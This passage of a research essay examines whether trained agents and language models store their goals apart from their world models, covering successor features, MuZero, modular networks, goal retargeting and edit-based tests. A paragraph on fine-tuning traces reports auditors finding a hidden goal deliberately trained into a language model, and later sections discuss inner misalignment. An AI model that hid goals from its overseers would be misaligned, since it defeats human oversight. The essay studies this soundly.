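With the fitted map, the hybrid reached 99% of the intact network's score when the reward was the same and 77% when it differed, though the second figure is uncertain because the hybrid's scores had a standard deviation of 287. Most of the incompatibility therefore came from the difference in seeds, which the fitted map corrected. The early layers seem to provide much of what the other reward requires.

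This is only weak evidence of a shared estimator. The early layers process four recent images and have no memory of earlier ones, so they may pass on most of what is in the images. The episodes with the slow reward were also three times as long, so the reward wasn't the only thing that changed.

A second experiment, with a simulated lunar lander, shows why the comparison between seeds matters. An intact network scored 221 under the original gravity. When the researchers joined layers from networks trained under different gravity, the average score was −242. But joining layers from networks trained under the same gravity with different seeds gave only 19, so about 44% of the loss would have occurred without any change in gravity.

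Reusing features for a new goal has worked less well. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained networks to reach one location, then reused their features to learn a route to a nearby one. For a common type of network, the old features were worse than starting from scratch, but they helped if the original training had also included well-designed additional tasks. This suggests that features learned from reward alone can be too specific to one goal, although earlier training may also slow learning by making a network harder to change.

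The representations in Halvagal and colleagues' maze networks should also depend on where the goal is. Two matching dead ends are equivalent only if neither contains the goal. If the goal moved into one of them, a DQN network would need to give them different values, and a PPO network would need to choose different moves in them. Training could then change which positions each network represents as similar. But the networks' input showed the whole maze from above, so they didn't need an estimator, and the experiment can't show how moving the goal would affect one.

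### Successor features

A designer can build part of the separation between the reward and everything else into the agent's value function, rather than rely on training to produce it. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extends the successor representation, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state. The agent in the paper instead predicts features, such as how many apples and pears it will collect.

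Let $\phi$ be the list of features at one step, and let $w$ list how much the owner values each feature. The reward is then $\phi^\top w$. The *successor features* $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of the features if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The value of the action is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

Suppose a robot has learned two policies. The first collects a discounted total of 5 apples and 1 pear, and the second collects 1 apple and 5 pears. If the robot's owner values both fruits equally, the reward weights for apples and pears are $w = (1,1)$, and each policy is worth 6. If the owner wants pears and dislikes apples, then $w = (-1,1)$, and the policies are worth −4 and 4. The robot doesn't have to relearn how much fruit each policy collects when $w$ changes, so $w$ is a representation of its goal.

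As with the successor representation, the separation is incomplete because $\psi^\pi$ depends on the policy. Suppose there is also a route that collects 4 of each fruit, worth 8 to an owner who values them equally. If the route begins with two turns that neither policy makes, none of the robot's predictions at the start include it. The robot may miss the best route even if it has been given its owner's exact preferences.

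Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and picks the action with the highest value. If the predictions are exact, the result is at least as good as the best stored policy. They also prove that the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\right)$$

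compared with the best policy for the new goal. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, $w_j$ are the goals for which the agent has learned optimal policies, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the predicted values. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\phi_{\max}$ is 1, the nearest old goal is 0.1 away and the predictions are exact, the loss is at most 2. If $w$ has length 1, no policy can earn more than 10.

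The method was tested in a simulated building with four rooms and three kinds of object. The objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. An agent using the method earned more than twice as much reward per task as one that reused old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning.

But this agent created a new set of successor features each time the reward changed, so its predictions were still specific to particular goals even though its reward weights were separate. In a reward-swap experiment, those predictions would differ between agents even if both had the same knowledge of how the building worked. *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022) found such a difference in a simulated maze. The predictions a network learned while seeking a reward were clearly different from those it learned in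 free exploration, and mostly left out side passages that would have been detours.

The choice of features limits the possible goals too. If the robot's features count only apples and pears, no setting of $w$ can make it look for mushrooms.

### Which weights change in a language model?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model already trained on a large amount of text. If the goal had its own small part of the model, this training might change only that part. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed effectively the same. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

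The weights that changed were spread across nearly all of the model's weight matrices rather than forming a separate component, and together they could affect almost every direction in which those matrices can act. Even 20% of a model with 7 billion weights is 1.4 billion weights. And even if few weights change, they may contain more than the goal, as the constant in the heater's chip showed.

The type of training data seems to explain the small number of changed weights better than the use of reward does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 90% of the weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, but only about 7% did after training on preferences between answers unlike the model's own output. These figures depend on the researchers' threshold, which treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

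The researchers then checked whether different training runs changed the same weights. The table gives the share of each run's changed weights that the other run also changed.

| What differed between the runs | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 37% and 37% | 61% and 61% |
| Training data | 15% and 37% | 27% and 67% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 23% and 13% | 59% and 33% |

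In the second comparison, one run learned from general preferences and the other from correct answers to maths problems, so both the objective and the data changed. The weights changed by the two runs overlapped nearly twice as much as expected by chance. The overlap should have been close to chance if each objective had its own set of weights, so training may reuse many of the same weights for different objectives. However, the runs changed different numbers of weights, so the table can't show exactly how much of the difference came from the objective.

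### Traces of fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues compared activity instead of weights. They ran 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, and the original version of each, on 10,000 texts unrelated to those purposes. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they averaged the difference in activity between the two versions.

This average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added it to the activity of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model wrote about baking in response to unrelated requests. They also gave an automated investigator information from these differences and let it send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An investigator without this information succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

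A readable difference doesn't show whether a model's goals or its beliefs have changed, because the same method worked on both false facts and a love of cats. The love of cats was the only simple preference among the 33 models. Twenty of the others had learned false facts, six had learned from harmful advice, and six had learned a word-guessing game.

The traces also seem to result partly from unusually narrow training. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing that topic. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant difference, the three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data made the traces much harder for the investigator to use. General training to follow instructions in a chat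 left little or no trace.

A more direct test would train several copies of one model on the same varied prompts but with opposite rewards, such as one for short answers and one for long ones. Copies with the same reward but different seeds would show how much variation comes from the seed alone. Since both groups would get the same prompts, any consistent difference between them would come from the reward and the behaviour it produced.

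Minder and colleagues also describe earlier work in which automated auditors uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. An auditor can find such a goal by combining clues from the model's answers and activity, so its success doesn't imply that the goal is stored in one place or that anyone could replace it without affecting the model's knowledge.

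## Can a network be made to keep its goal apart from its world model?

To keep the goal out of a network's world model, a designer can limit which weights the reward may change. Training adjusts the weights using the *gradient*, which lists how a small change in each weight would alter the total reward. If the designer blocks this gradient before it reaches the world model, the world model's weights are trained only on other objectives, such as predicting the next camera image.

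In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber kept the goal apart from the world model by training the model first. One network learns to compress the agent's observations, and a recurrent network learns how they develop over time. A separate policy then reads the recurrent network's activity and learns to earn reward. The reward never directly changes the model's weights, but it can affect them indirectly if the agent's pursuit of reward determines what data the model learns from. *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) also describes this design.

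The Dreamer agents weaken the boundary between goal and world model. Their model learns to predict rewards as well as observations, and their policy learns from experience that the model simulates. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, weakens the boundary further, because its model learns to predict only quantities that matter for the task.

### A model that only has to get the values right

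MuZero encodes its current observation as a list of numbers. For each action it considers, its model predicts the next list and the reward, and from each list it predicts a value and a policy. A search through possible sequences of actions then uses these predictions to choose a move. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that training runs the model alongside a recorded episode and penalizes errors in its predictions of the rewards, the value, and the actions that the search favoured. Training does not require the lists to describe the board or the screen.

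Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason why this can work. An agent can calculate the value of a policy $\pi$ by starting with any guess $v$ about the value of each state and repeatedly applying the *Bellman update*,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E\left[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\right],$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy chooses and $s'$ is the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same update for every combination. An agent that will only ever use those policies and functions can plan equally well with either model.

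Suppose a robot uses a faulty lift that takes it to floor 1 or floor 3 with equal probability. The robot can choose between two models of the lift, neither exactly right. Its first owner values floors 1, 2 and 3 at 2, 6 and 10. A second owner values floor 2 at 10 and the others at 0. The last two columns give the undiscounted average value of taking the lift.

| | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Value to first owner | Value to second owner |
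|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lift | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 | 5 |

Model B is value equivalent to the real lift for the first owner, even though it predicts that half the rides will end on a floor the lift never reaches. If the second owner takes over the robot, the same model makes a useless lift look worthwhile.

Model A has the opposite problem. After one ride to each of floors 1 and 3, it gives those results a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.06 for model B, so the usual method of fitting a model to data would choose A. The first owner would then get the wrong value, even though a model with the right one was available. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. In the same year, Nathan Lambert and colleagues called the problem *objective mismatch*. Training rewards a model for accurate predictions,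 but the agent needs it to choose actions, and better predictions don't always lead to better control.

The mismatch can be larger when a model with limited capacity has to predict images. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key that fills ten pixels of the image, while a television showing a repeating film fills 1,000. The model may reduce its error more by learning the film than by tracking the key. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the general point that classical methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment because they don't account for the model's intended use.

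The more goals an agent has, the less room there is for a model like B. With ten states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 360 degrees of freedom. If the model's updates must be right for every policy, Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that five independent value functions leave at most 200 degrees of freedom and ten leave none. With ten, only the true model remains, provided the network can represent it. As in Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent with enough different goals needs an accurate model of the dynamics, while an agent with one goal may not.

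### Tests of MuZero's model

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a lunar lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then used the learned models to predict how much reward various policies would earn over a limited number of steps, and compared the predictions with what the policies earned in the real environment.

MuZero's model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies. Its errors grew as a policy became less like the one that collected its training data, which limited how much planning could improve MuZero's play. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because it favours actions to which the policy network already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

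Researchers disagree about how much the model contributes. An earlier study, cited by He and colleagues, found that planning after training improved little on the policy network alone in most domains. He and colleagues found that planning helped substantially throughout training in their three environments, but some of that benefit may have come from the separate value network that the search also uses.

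These results suggest that MuZero's model may work poorly for a new goal, because a new goal would usually call for different behaviour, and the model is least accurate about unfamiliar behaviour. But He and colleagues didn't change the reward, and a model trained to predict observations would also be less accurate if its training data were narrow, so we don't know how much of the error comes from MuZero's goal-directed training.

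### Separate variables for the task and the state

In *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021) studied agents that have to work out what their task is. The task, such as reaching an unknown position, stays the same for several episodes, while the state changes at every step. Their model therefore represents the task with a fixed variable and the state with a changing one. It learns both variables by predicting observations and rewards, and the policy takes them as input. The gradient from the policy's reward doesn't reach the model, and Akuzawa and colleagues found that letting it through was typically unnecessary.

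In a grid world, the model separated information about the hidden task from information about the state. In simulated robot-control tasks, the agent needed less training data than earlier methods and reached higher final performance.

The task variable sometimes became uninformative during training, because the model could make its predictions from the state variable alone. Preventing this required changing the training objective. The task variable also represents more than the goal. Tasks in this framework can differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, and the model uses the task variable to predict states and observations too. Someone who changed it to redirect the agent might also change what the agent expected its actions to do.

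A weaker approach is to restrict what the policy can read. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a recurrent network whose policy sees only an estimate and its uncertainty. In a small test, an agent received noisy readings of a hidden number, either 1 or −1, and had to decide when to stop and guess. Its average return was 0.919, compared with 0.924 for an ordinary recurrent summary. When the readings were noisier than in training, its return was 0.650, compared with 0.643. Both differences are smaller than the reported variation across the three training runs. The design also uses an ordinary reward-based objective without blocking the gradient, so the goal can still shape the quantity labeled an estimate.

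### A world model that never learns

The reward can't change a world model that engineers build by hand and then keep fixed. *World–Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model by connecting estimators for quantities such as the positions of objects, using known facts about geometry, movement and sensors. It describes a task by its costs. The system calculates how each motor command would change those costs along different paths through the estimators, and a small learned policy sets the weight of each path.

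The researchers tested the system on three tasks for teams of robots: searching for targets, handing an object from one arm to another around an obstacle, and getting through a door that opens only while a robot stands on a pressure plate. Agents that learned everything from scratch scored close to zero on all three. The factored system did much better, although existing heuristics did about as well as it did on the search task. Its performance fell by only 5% when it was trained with two to six search targets and then tested with ten.

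The system also worked on real robots without retraining. Two versions of the policy, one trained on rewards and one on demonstrations, each succeeded in all eight searches, and the system completed nine of ten handovers. The version trained on demonstrations failed one of its four attempts at the pressure-plate task. It had failed the same way in simulation, so the researchers could trace the fault to the learned policy rather than the world model.

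This is good evidence that a fixed world model can be reused, but weaker evidence for separation itself. The hand-built model gave the system knowledge that the systems it was compared with had to learn. A better comparison would be with an agent that starts with the same model but lets the reward change it.

The boundary isn't always obvious either. Sebastián and colleagues point out that the best way to grip a hammer depends on its shape and weight, and on whether the robot will drive a nail or pass the hammer to a teammate. An engineer could put this knowledge on either side of the boundary. They also assume that the engineers can fully describe the relevant part of the world, which is much harder in a kitchen than in a bare arena.

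### A modular network in a navigation task

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, tested what happens when the reward trains the parts on both sides of a boundary within a network. They used a virtual task that macaques had already learned. A target appears on the ground 1 to 4 metres away and disappears after 0.3 seconds. The subject steers with a joystick and has to stop within 65 centimetres of the remembered location. There are no lasting landmarks, so the subject has to work out its position from its own commands and the apparent motion of the ground.

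Each artificial agent had an *actor*, which chose its actions, and a *critic*, which estimated the value of those actions and provided the actor's training signal. In a holistic actor or critic, a single recurrent network did everything. In a modular one, a recurrent network passed its output to a second network that had no memory, so only the first could combine evidence over time. In the modular critic, only the second network received the current action, so only it could calculate the action's value. The modular actor had no such restriction, so both of its networks could help choose the action.

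All the agents learned to stop close to the target, but they weighed the evidence differently. The noise in the effect of their commands had twice the standard deviation of the noise in their speed readings, so the best estimate of speed lies 80% of the way from the prediction to the reading. After training, the researchers increased each kind of noise and compared the agents' drop in performance with that of agents using a form of Kalman filter.

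The fully modular agent behaved most like a filter that relied mainly on observations, which was the right balance. Agents with holistic critics behaved more like a filter that relied mainly on predictions. The holistic agent learned the right balance only after about ten times as much training.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the agents' weights and tested them on two new tasks. In one, the joystick moved the agent 1.5 or 2 times as fast as before. In the other, an unexpected push lasting one second sent it off course. Agents with modular critics adapted better in both. With the faster joystick, the fully modular agent made the smallest errors, which were comparable to the monkeys'.

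The internal estimates showed the same pattern. A linear probe could read every agent's position accurately from its actor's recurrent network under the original conditions. With the faster joystick, the probe was less accurate for the agents that adapted poorly, even though the researchers fitted a new probe for each speed. Pushes also disturbed the estimates more in agents with holistic critics.

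To check whether the benefit came just from having more parts, the researchers trained five critics with similar numbers of weights for longer and compared them.

| Critic | Parts | Where the current action enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (holistic) | One recurrent network | The whole network |
| 2 | Two recurrent networks | Both parts |
| 3 | A recurrent network, then one without memory | Both parts |
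| 4 | Two recurrent networks | Second part only |
| 5 (modular) | A recurrent network, then one without memory | Second part only |

Critic 5 led to the best performance in the new tasks. Critic 3 has the same two kinds of part but did no better than the holistic critic, so the specialization of the parts mattered more than their number.

Much of the benefit of modularity came from better training. An actor given a Kalman filter but trained with a holistic critic took less efficient paths than the fully modular agent, even though the critic plays no role after training.

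The modular agent's advantage also depended on the choice of new tasks. Both tasks made the agent's predictions unreliable, because those predictions didn't account for the faster joystick or the push. Modular agents that had trained with noisier observations relied more on predictions and adapted worse. When the researchers made observations much noisier than predictions after training, the holistic agent performed better, because it already relied on predictions.

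None of these tests changed the reward, so they don't show that an agent's goal was separate from its estimates. The boundary separated memory from the calculation of value, but the memory had to include each trial's target, and the reward trained the recurrent network that held that target.

### Can training pressures produce the split?

Experiments with simulated evolution suggest that a network can become modular without a designer assigning its parts. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits for goals that kept changing but shared subproblems. For example, a circuit might first have to detect whether two pairs of inputs both contain a mismatch, and later whether at least one pair does. Both goals require the same two comparisons. Circuits that evolved under such changes became modular, while those that evolved for a fixed goal usually didn't.

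Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that evolving networks can become more modular even when their goal stays the same. This happened when they selected networks for having few connections as well as for performing well.

Neither pressure necessarily separates a goal from a world model. In the example of the two pairs, the natural modules are the two comparisons. If a robot has two arms that never interact, the network with the least wiring would separate the left arm from the right, and each module could still mix estimation with control. As in the comparison of factored and merged controllers, separating the goal from the world model becomes useful only when goals vary while the world stays the same.

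These networks also evolved through selection, and gradient-based training may behave differently. Using a small artificial network whose conditions they could control precisely, Béna and Goodman (2025) found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that modular structure doesn't in general guarantee specialized function. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a critic with the right parts but the wrong inputs gave no advantage.

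### What an imposed boundary can't prevent

Separation can also make an agent perform worse. Gangwani and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert's movements from incomplete observations. A recurrent module produced a belief, and a policy used that belief to choose actions. The agents did substantially better when the imitation objective helped train the belief module than when the module learned only to predict observations.

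But the imitation objective could also damage the belief. It rewarded the agent when another network couldn't distinguish its beliefs and actions from the expert's, and one way to make the beliefs match is to produce the same one for every history. To prevent this, Gangwani and colleagues also trained the module to predict past and future observations and sequences of actions. Their best agent therefore combined a task objective with general prediction, without a strict boundary between them.

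Even with a strict boundary, a controller can learn facts about the world. Suppose a heater's estimator always reads 1 degree too high, and the reward trains only the controller. If the owner wants 20 °C, the controller will learn to keep the estimate at 21. Its apparent setpoint includes the estimator's error, so if an engineer later repairs the estimator, the room will be 1 degree too warm. A controller with a memory and access to raw observations could learn an entire estimator of its own. Akuzawa and colleagues gave their policy the raw observations to stabilize early training, but it had no memory.

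A world model can also absorb the agent's preferences. As with the LQG filter, a model that doesn't receive the agent's actions has to build the agent's habits into its predictions. If a delivery robot always turns left at a junction because its customers are on that side, such a model will learn to predict the left-hand corridor, and it will be wrong once a new goal makes the robot turn right. A model that receives the actions avoids this, but it will still predict the right-hand corridor poorly if the robot has never been there.

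*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes recent systems called *world-action models*, which are designed to learn to predict observations and generate actions together, often with shared internal representations. Zhu's mathematical framework still has separate variables for the environment, which determines what follows from an action, and the task, which determines the reward. But one network can learn both how the world responds to actions and which actions an agent tends to take. Language models learn from text that contains both kinds of information, and they can predict the next word without storing the two separately.

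## How can a goal be located if it is not a separate part?

If a network's goal and its knowledge share the same weights, nobody can replace one and keep the other just by swapping a component. But Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes making AI systems safe in a very similar way, by finding the goal inside a trained network and overwriting it, which he calls retargeting the search.

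### Rewriting the target of a search

The proposal assumes that the network has an internal concept that would make a good target, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the network has a general-purpose search process, which can take in any target and look for actions that would bring it about. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search. The network would keep its knowledge and use it for the new goal.

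If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, which is that a network may learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. People would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that researchers would have to write the target in the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. Retargeting is still his aim in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), but he describes how networks represent their environment as a wide-open question.

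Retargeting requires more than a factored network. The control gain in an LQG controller depends on both the goal and the dynamics, so an engineer who changes the goal has to solve a Riccati equation again. A search process would have to do an equivalent calculation itself whenever its target changed.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that search is slower than rules of thumb, and that training favours efficient computation. A network might generate ten plans and pick the best. Most of its behaviour would then depend on how it generated the ten, and changing how it chose among them might have little effect. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches through moves but relies on specialised rules for judging whether a position is winning. Those rules, and its tables of solved endgames, would be useless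 if the goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment but not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide for any destination. He also pointed out that people do almost arbitrary tasks at work. Shah accepted that a trained network could have such a design, but still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the domains they were trained on. If he is right, a retargeted network might know as much as before and still be bad at pursuing its new goal.

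CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory that human values are many separate influences on decisions, called *shards*, which become active in particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to this, such as the decision to spend time together. If networks acquire their motivation in the same way, they have no single target to overwrite, and overwriting one shard would change behaviour only in the contexts that activate it.

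Even a separate goal might be a detailed model rather than a single adjustable value. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, but represents how an agent wants the world to be. For example, someone building a cathedral may have a detailed picture of the ideal one without being able to score every flawed alternative. A goal like this could be as large as a world model and share many of its concepts.

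One small experiment's results look more like shards than like a search with a target. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) tried to retarget a transformer with about 5 million weights that had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes could predict the agent's next achievement from its activations, but probes fitted to the raw observation did just as well. Editing the activations along the probes' directions didn't redirect the agent.

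Editing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as for killing cows or making torches. Transplanting only the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most made the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. After a transplant for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both. But each goal had its own set of weights, and the experimenter found no common place in the network where an arbitrary goal could be inserted. The post interprets the transplants as strengthening reflexes the agent already had. The experiment measured only reward, so it doesn't show whether the agent's predictions stayed the same.

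### Supplying the goal from outside

A designer could instead build an agent without a goal and supply one later. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes training a world model only to predict observations, then attaching a hand-written search process to it. A good enough world model would include a description of the agent's human operator. Researchers would extract the operator's policy from the model, infer the operator's goals, and give those goals to the search process.

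The proposal lists serious difficulties, including that it is unclear even in principle how to identify the part of a neural network that describes a particular person. A program that searched the world model for agents might also find chess programs and thermometers, whose goals are simpler than a person's. After working on the idea, one of its three proposers concluded that the main problem was inner misalignment, because the world model or the learned shortcuts in the search might develop goals of their own.

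Some people argue more broadly that developers can divide agency into parts and build capabilities without desires. Besides a goal, an agent needs an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and a way to act. A route-finding app can plan a journey without wanting to go anywhere, and a more powerful planner might plan for any goal its user supplied. Proponents acknowledge that training a strong general planner may accidentally give it goals that distort its plans. Passing all the relevant context between parts may also be inefficient. An agent's goal affects what it needs to find out, so parts that developed together may work better than arbitrary combinations.

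### A test with two arms

Researchers can test whether part of a network holds a goal or an estimate by editing it and measuring both actions and predictions. The test has two arms:

- In the *goal arm*, they change a supposed goal representation. The agent's actions should change to suit the new goal, and its predictions should stay the same.
- In the *estimate arm*, they change a supposed estimate. The agent's predictions should change, and its actions should change in the way that its old goal requires.

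Comparing predictions requires holding the action fixed, because an agent that acts differently should also expect different results. For example, after the reading of 10, Ann's controller has an estimate of 6.18 and its action is −2.41, so the next reading should be about 3.77.

| Edit | Action | Predicted next reading for an action of −2.41 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.41 | 3.77 |
| Effort weight lowered from 4 to 1 | −3.82 | 3.77 |
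| Estimate lowered from 6.18 to 4 | −1.56 | 1.59 |
| Merged device: stored action changed to −3.82 | −3.82 | 7.37 |

The last row is for the device that stores only its latest action, with an added output that converts the stored number into Ann's prediction. The edit produces the same action as the lower effort weight, so a researcher who measured only actions would classify it as a change of goal. The prediction shows that the edit also changed the estimate.

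A value feature can pass the goal arm at first and fail when the dynamics change. Suppose a robot delivers to a kitchen down the left-hand corridor, and a researcher wants to send it to an office instead. The office is two steps away if the robot turns right and six if it turns left. Arriving is worth 1, and each step multiplies this by 0.9. The researcher finds the variables that hold the value of each turn and sets them to the correct values for the office, 0.81 for right and 0.53 for left. The robot turns right, and its predictions are unchanged.

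Then somebody locks a door in the right-hand corridor. A robot whose goal was the office would now go left, but the edited value for turning right is still 0.81. If the edited robot recalculates its values, it will use its old goal and head for the kitchen. The goal arm should therefore include a change in the dynamics, which would also expose an edit that had changed only the robot's current plan.

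### Scoring partial success

Most edits will pass only in part, so researchers need to measure how much an edit redirects the agent and how much it also changes the agent's predictions, which is the leak. Suppose an edit to Ann's controller moves the action from −2.41 to −3.40, when the new goal calls for −3.82. The edit has achieved 70% of the required change. Suppose it also raises the prediction for a fixed action by 0.20. Changing the estimate instead, by enough to produce the same action, would have raised that prediction by 2.54, so the leak is about 8%. Researchers should report both figures, because an edit can have a low leak simply by doing nothing.

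The score also needs baselines. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to have a different effect from no edit, a random edit, and an edit aimed at the wrong target. The edit must also start the intended sequence of later states, not just change one immediate output.

An edit can also cause changes simply by creating unusual activity. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots and predict the future as a short video. It mixes noise into the internal representation of that future at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, while preserving the mean and variance of each channel, and measures the effect on the robot's actions and success. This covers half of the estimate arm, and a complete version would replace the predicted future with a different but coherent one and check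 whether the new action suited it.

### What predictions add to actions

Ann's and Ben's controllers always choose the same actions but predict different readings. After the reading of 10, Ann's predicts 3.77 and Ben's predicts 1.49. The controller with an effort weight of 2 and an overestimated actuator, which also acts identically, predicts 2.3. Every candidate in that family gives a different prediction, so one prediction is enough to identify the right candidate.

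Predictions don't resolve every ambiguity. An agent that hates 20 °C and always chooses the action it ranks worst can make the same predictions as one that likes 20 °C and chooses the action it ranks best. Predictions also help identify the goal only if they come from the same estimate as the actions. A network could use one estimate for its prediction output and another for its control law. The estimate arm would reveal this, because editing either estimate would change only the predictions or only the actions.

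Reinforcement learning complicates this test for language models. They begin as predictors of text, but once reinforcement learning has trained a model to choose good answers, the probability it gives to its own next word is part of its policy. Researchers can ask the model what would happen if somebody took a particular action, but its goal may influence the answer, because answering is also an action. They should therefore include questions whose answers they can check and that the supposed goal gives the model no reason to answer misleadingly, and compare the model's answers with predictions decoded from its internal activity.

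Using a predictor as an agent can also mix its goal with its predictions. A commenter on Ngo's post describes agents that predict what a player would do in games that end in a win, and then do that. Suppose someone trains such a predictor on many rounds of the tiger problem, then asks it about rounds that end with the prize. If the player opens the right-hand door, the predictor will predict with certainty that the tiger is on the left, whatever sounds the player heard. Asking for success has changed the prediction for a fixed action, so the request fails the goal arm.

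Researchers have less evidence to use when a policy outputs only actions. They can freeze the policy and train a decoder to predict the next observation from its activity, but the decoder may do some of the estimating itself. They can also give the policy evidence whose meaning they know, like the lamp that distinguished the two birds. Otherwise they have to assume which model of the world the policy's estimator uses.

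### Results of recent interventions

Published experiments have mostly covered only parts of this test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies an agent that pushes boxes around a grid, comes close to measuring both sides. The researchers used probes to find how the agent represented its planned moves and the planned movements of the boxes, then edited those representations. In levels built for the purpose, the edits made the agent form and carry out a worse plan.

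The decoded plan predicts how the agent and the boxes will move, so this experiment shows an internal forecast and the behaviour changing together. But the edit changed a route without giving the agent a new goal. Because the forecast already includes the agent's choices, it also can't show whether the agent's knowledge of what each move would do stayed the same.

In robotics, *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a policy's representation of the future with one from a case with a different goal. This changed the policy's actions, while sham replacements did not, but there was little evidence that the actions moved towards the other goal. Only two of the interpretable comparisons involved different target objects, and both started from the same arrangement. The experiment measured goal preference from the movements the policy commanded and didn't test whether the robot completed the task.

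*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an even clearer negative result. It tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world, replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a version of the grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The experiment measured only the effect on the model's action, which never changed in the 456 runs that replaced activity in a single layer. The goal's position may be spread over several layers, or later layers may recover it from the input. Replacing the activity in all the layers always changed the action, but this is close to showing the model the other grid, so it is little help in locating the goal.

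Another possible mistake is to attribute someone else's goal to the network. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a network to observe simulated agents and represent their beliefs and desires in separate channels. The researchers edited only the desire channel and found that the network's new prediction was consistent, under the simulator's assumptions, with the goal the simulated agent chose after the same change. This is good evidence that a network can represent an agent's desires separately from that agent's beliefs, but the edit changed a prediction and did not change the network's own objective. A language model could similarly represent the desires of its user or of a character in a story, and someone using a probe might mistake them for the model's own.

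### When no part passes

Researchers may still find a direction in a network's activity that shifts its choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model chose between two tasks. Adding such a direction, called a *preference vector*, to the activity for one task's description and subtracting it from the other's controlled the choice, even when one task was harmful and the other benign. A random direction of the same size had no effect. When both tasks were benign and the researchers edited the activity for only one, subtracting the vector could control the choice completely, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose that task.

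The edits worked best around layer 23, whereas a probe for preferences generalised best at layer 32, so the place where a preference is easiest to read may not be the best place to change it. These results cover only the model's choices, so they don't show whether the vector makes a task more attractive or changes the model's predictions about what the task involves. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models this kind of edit as a change in the odds a model gives to different concepts, which would make it closer to a change of belief. Asking the model to predict each task's difficulty and consequences before and after the edit would help distinguish the two explanations.

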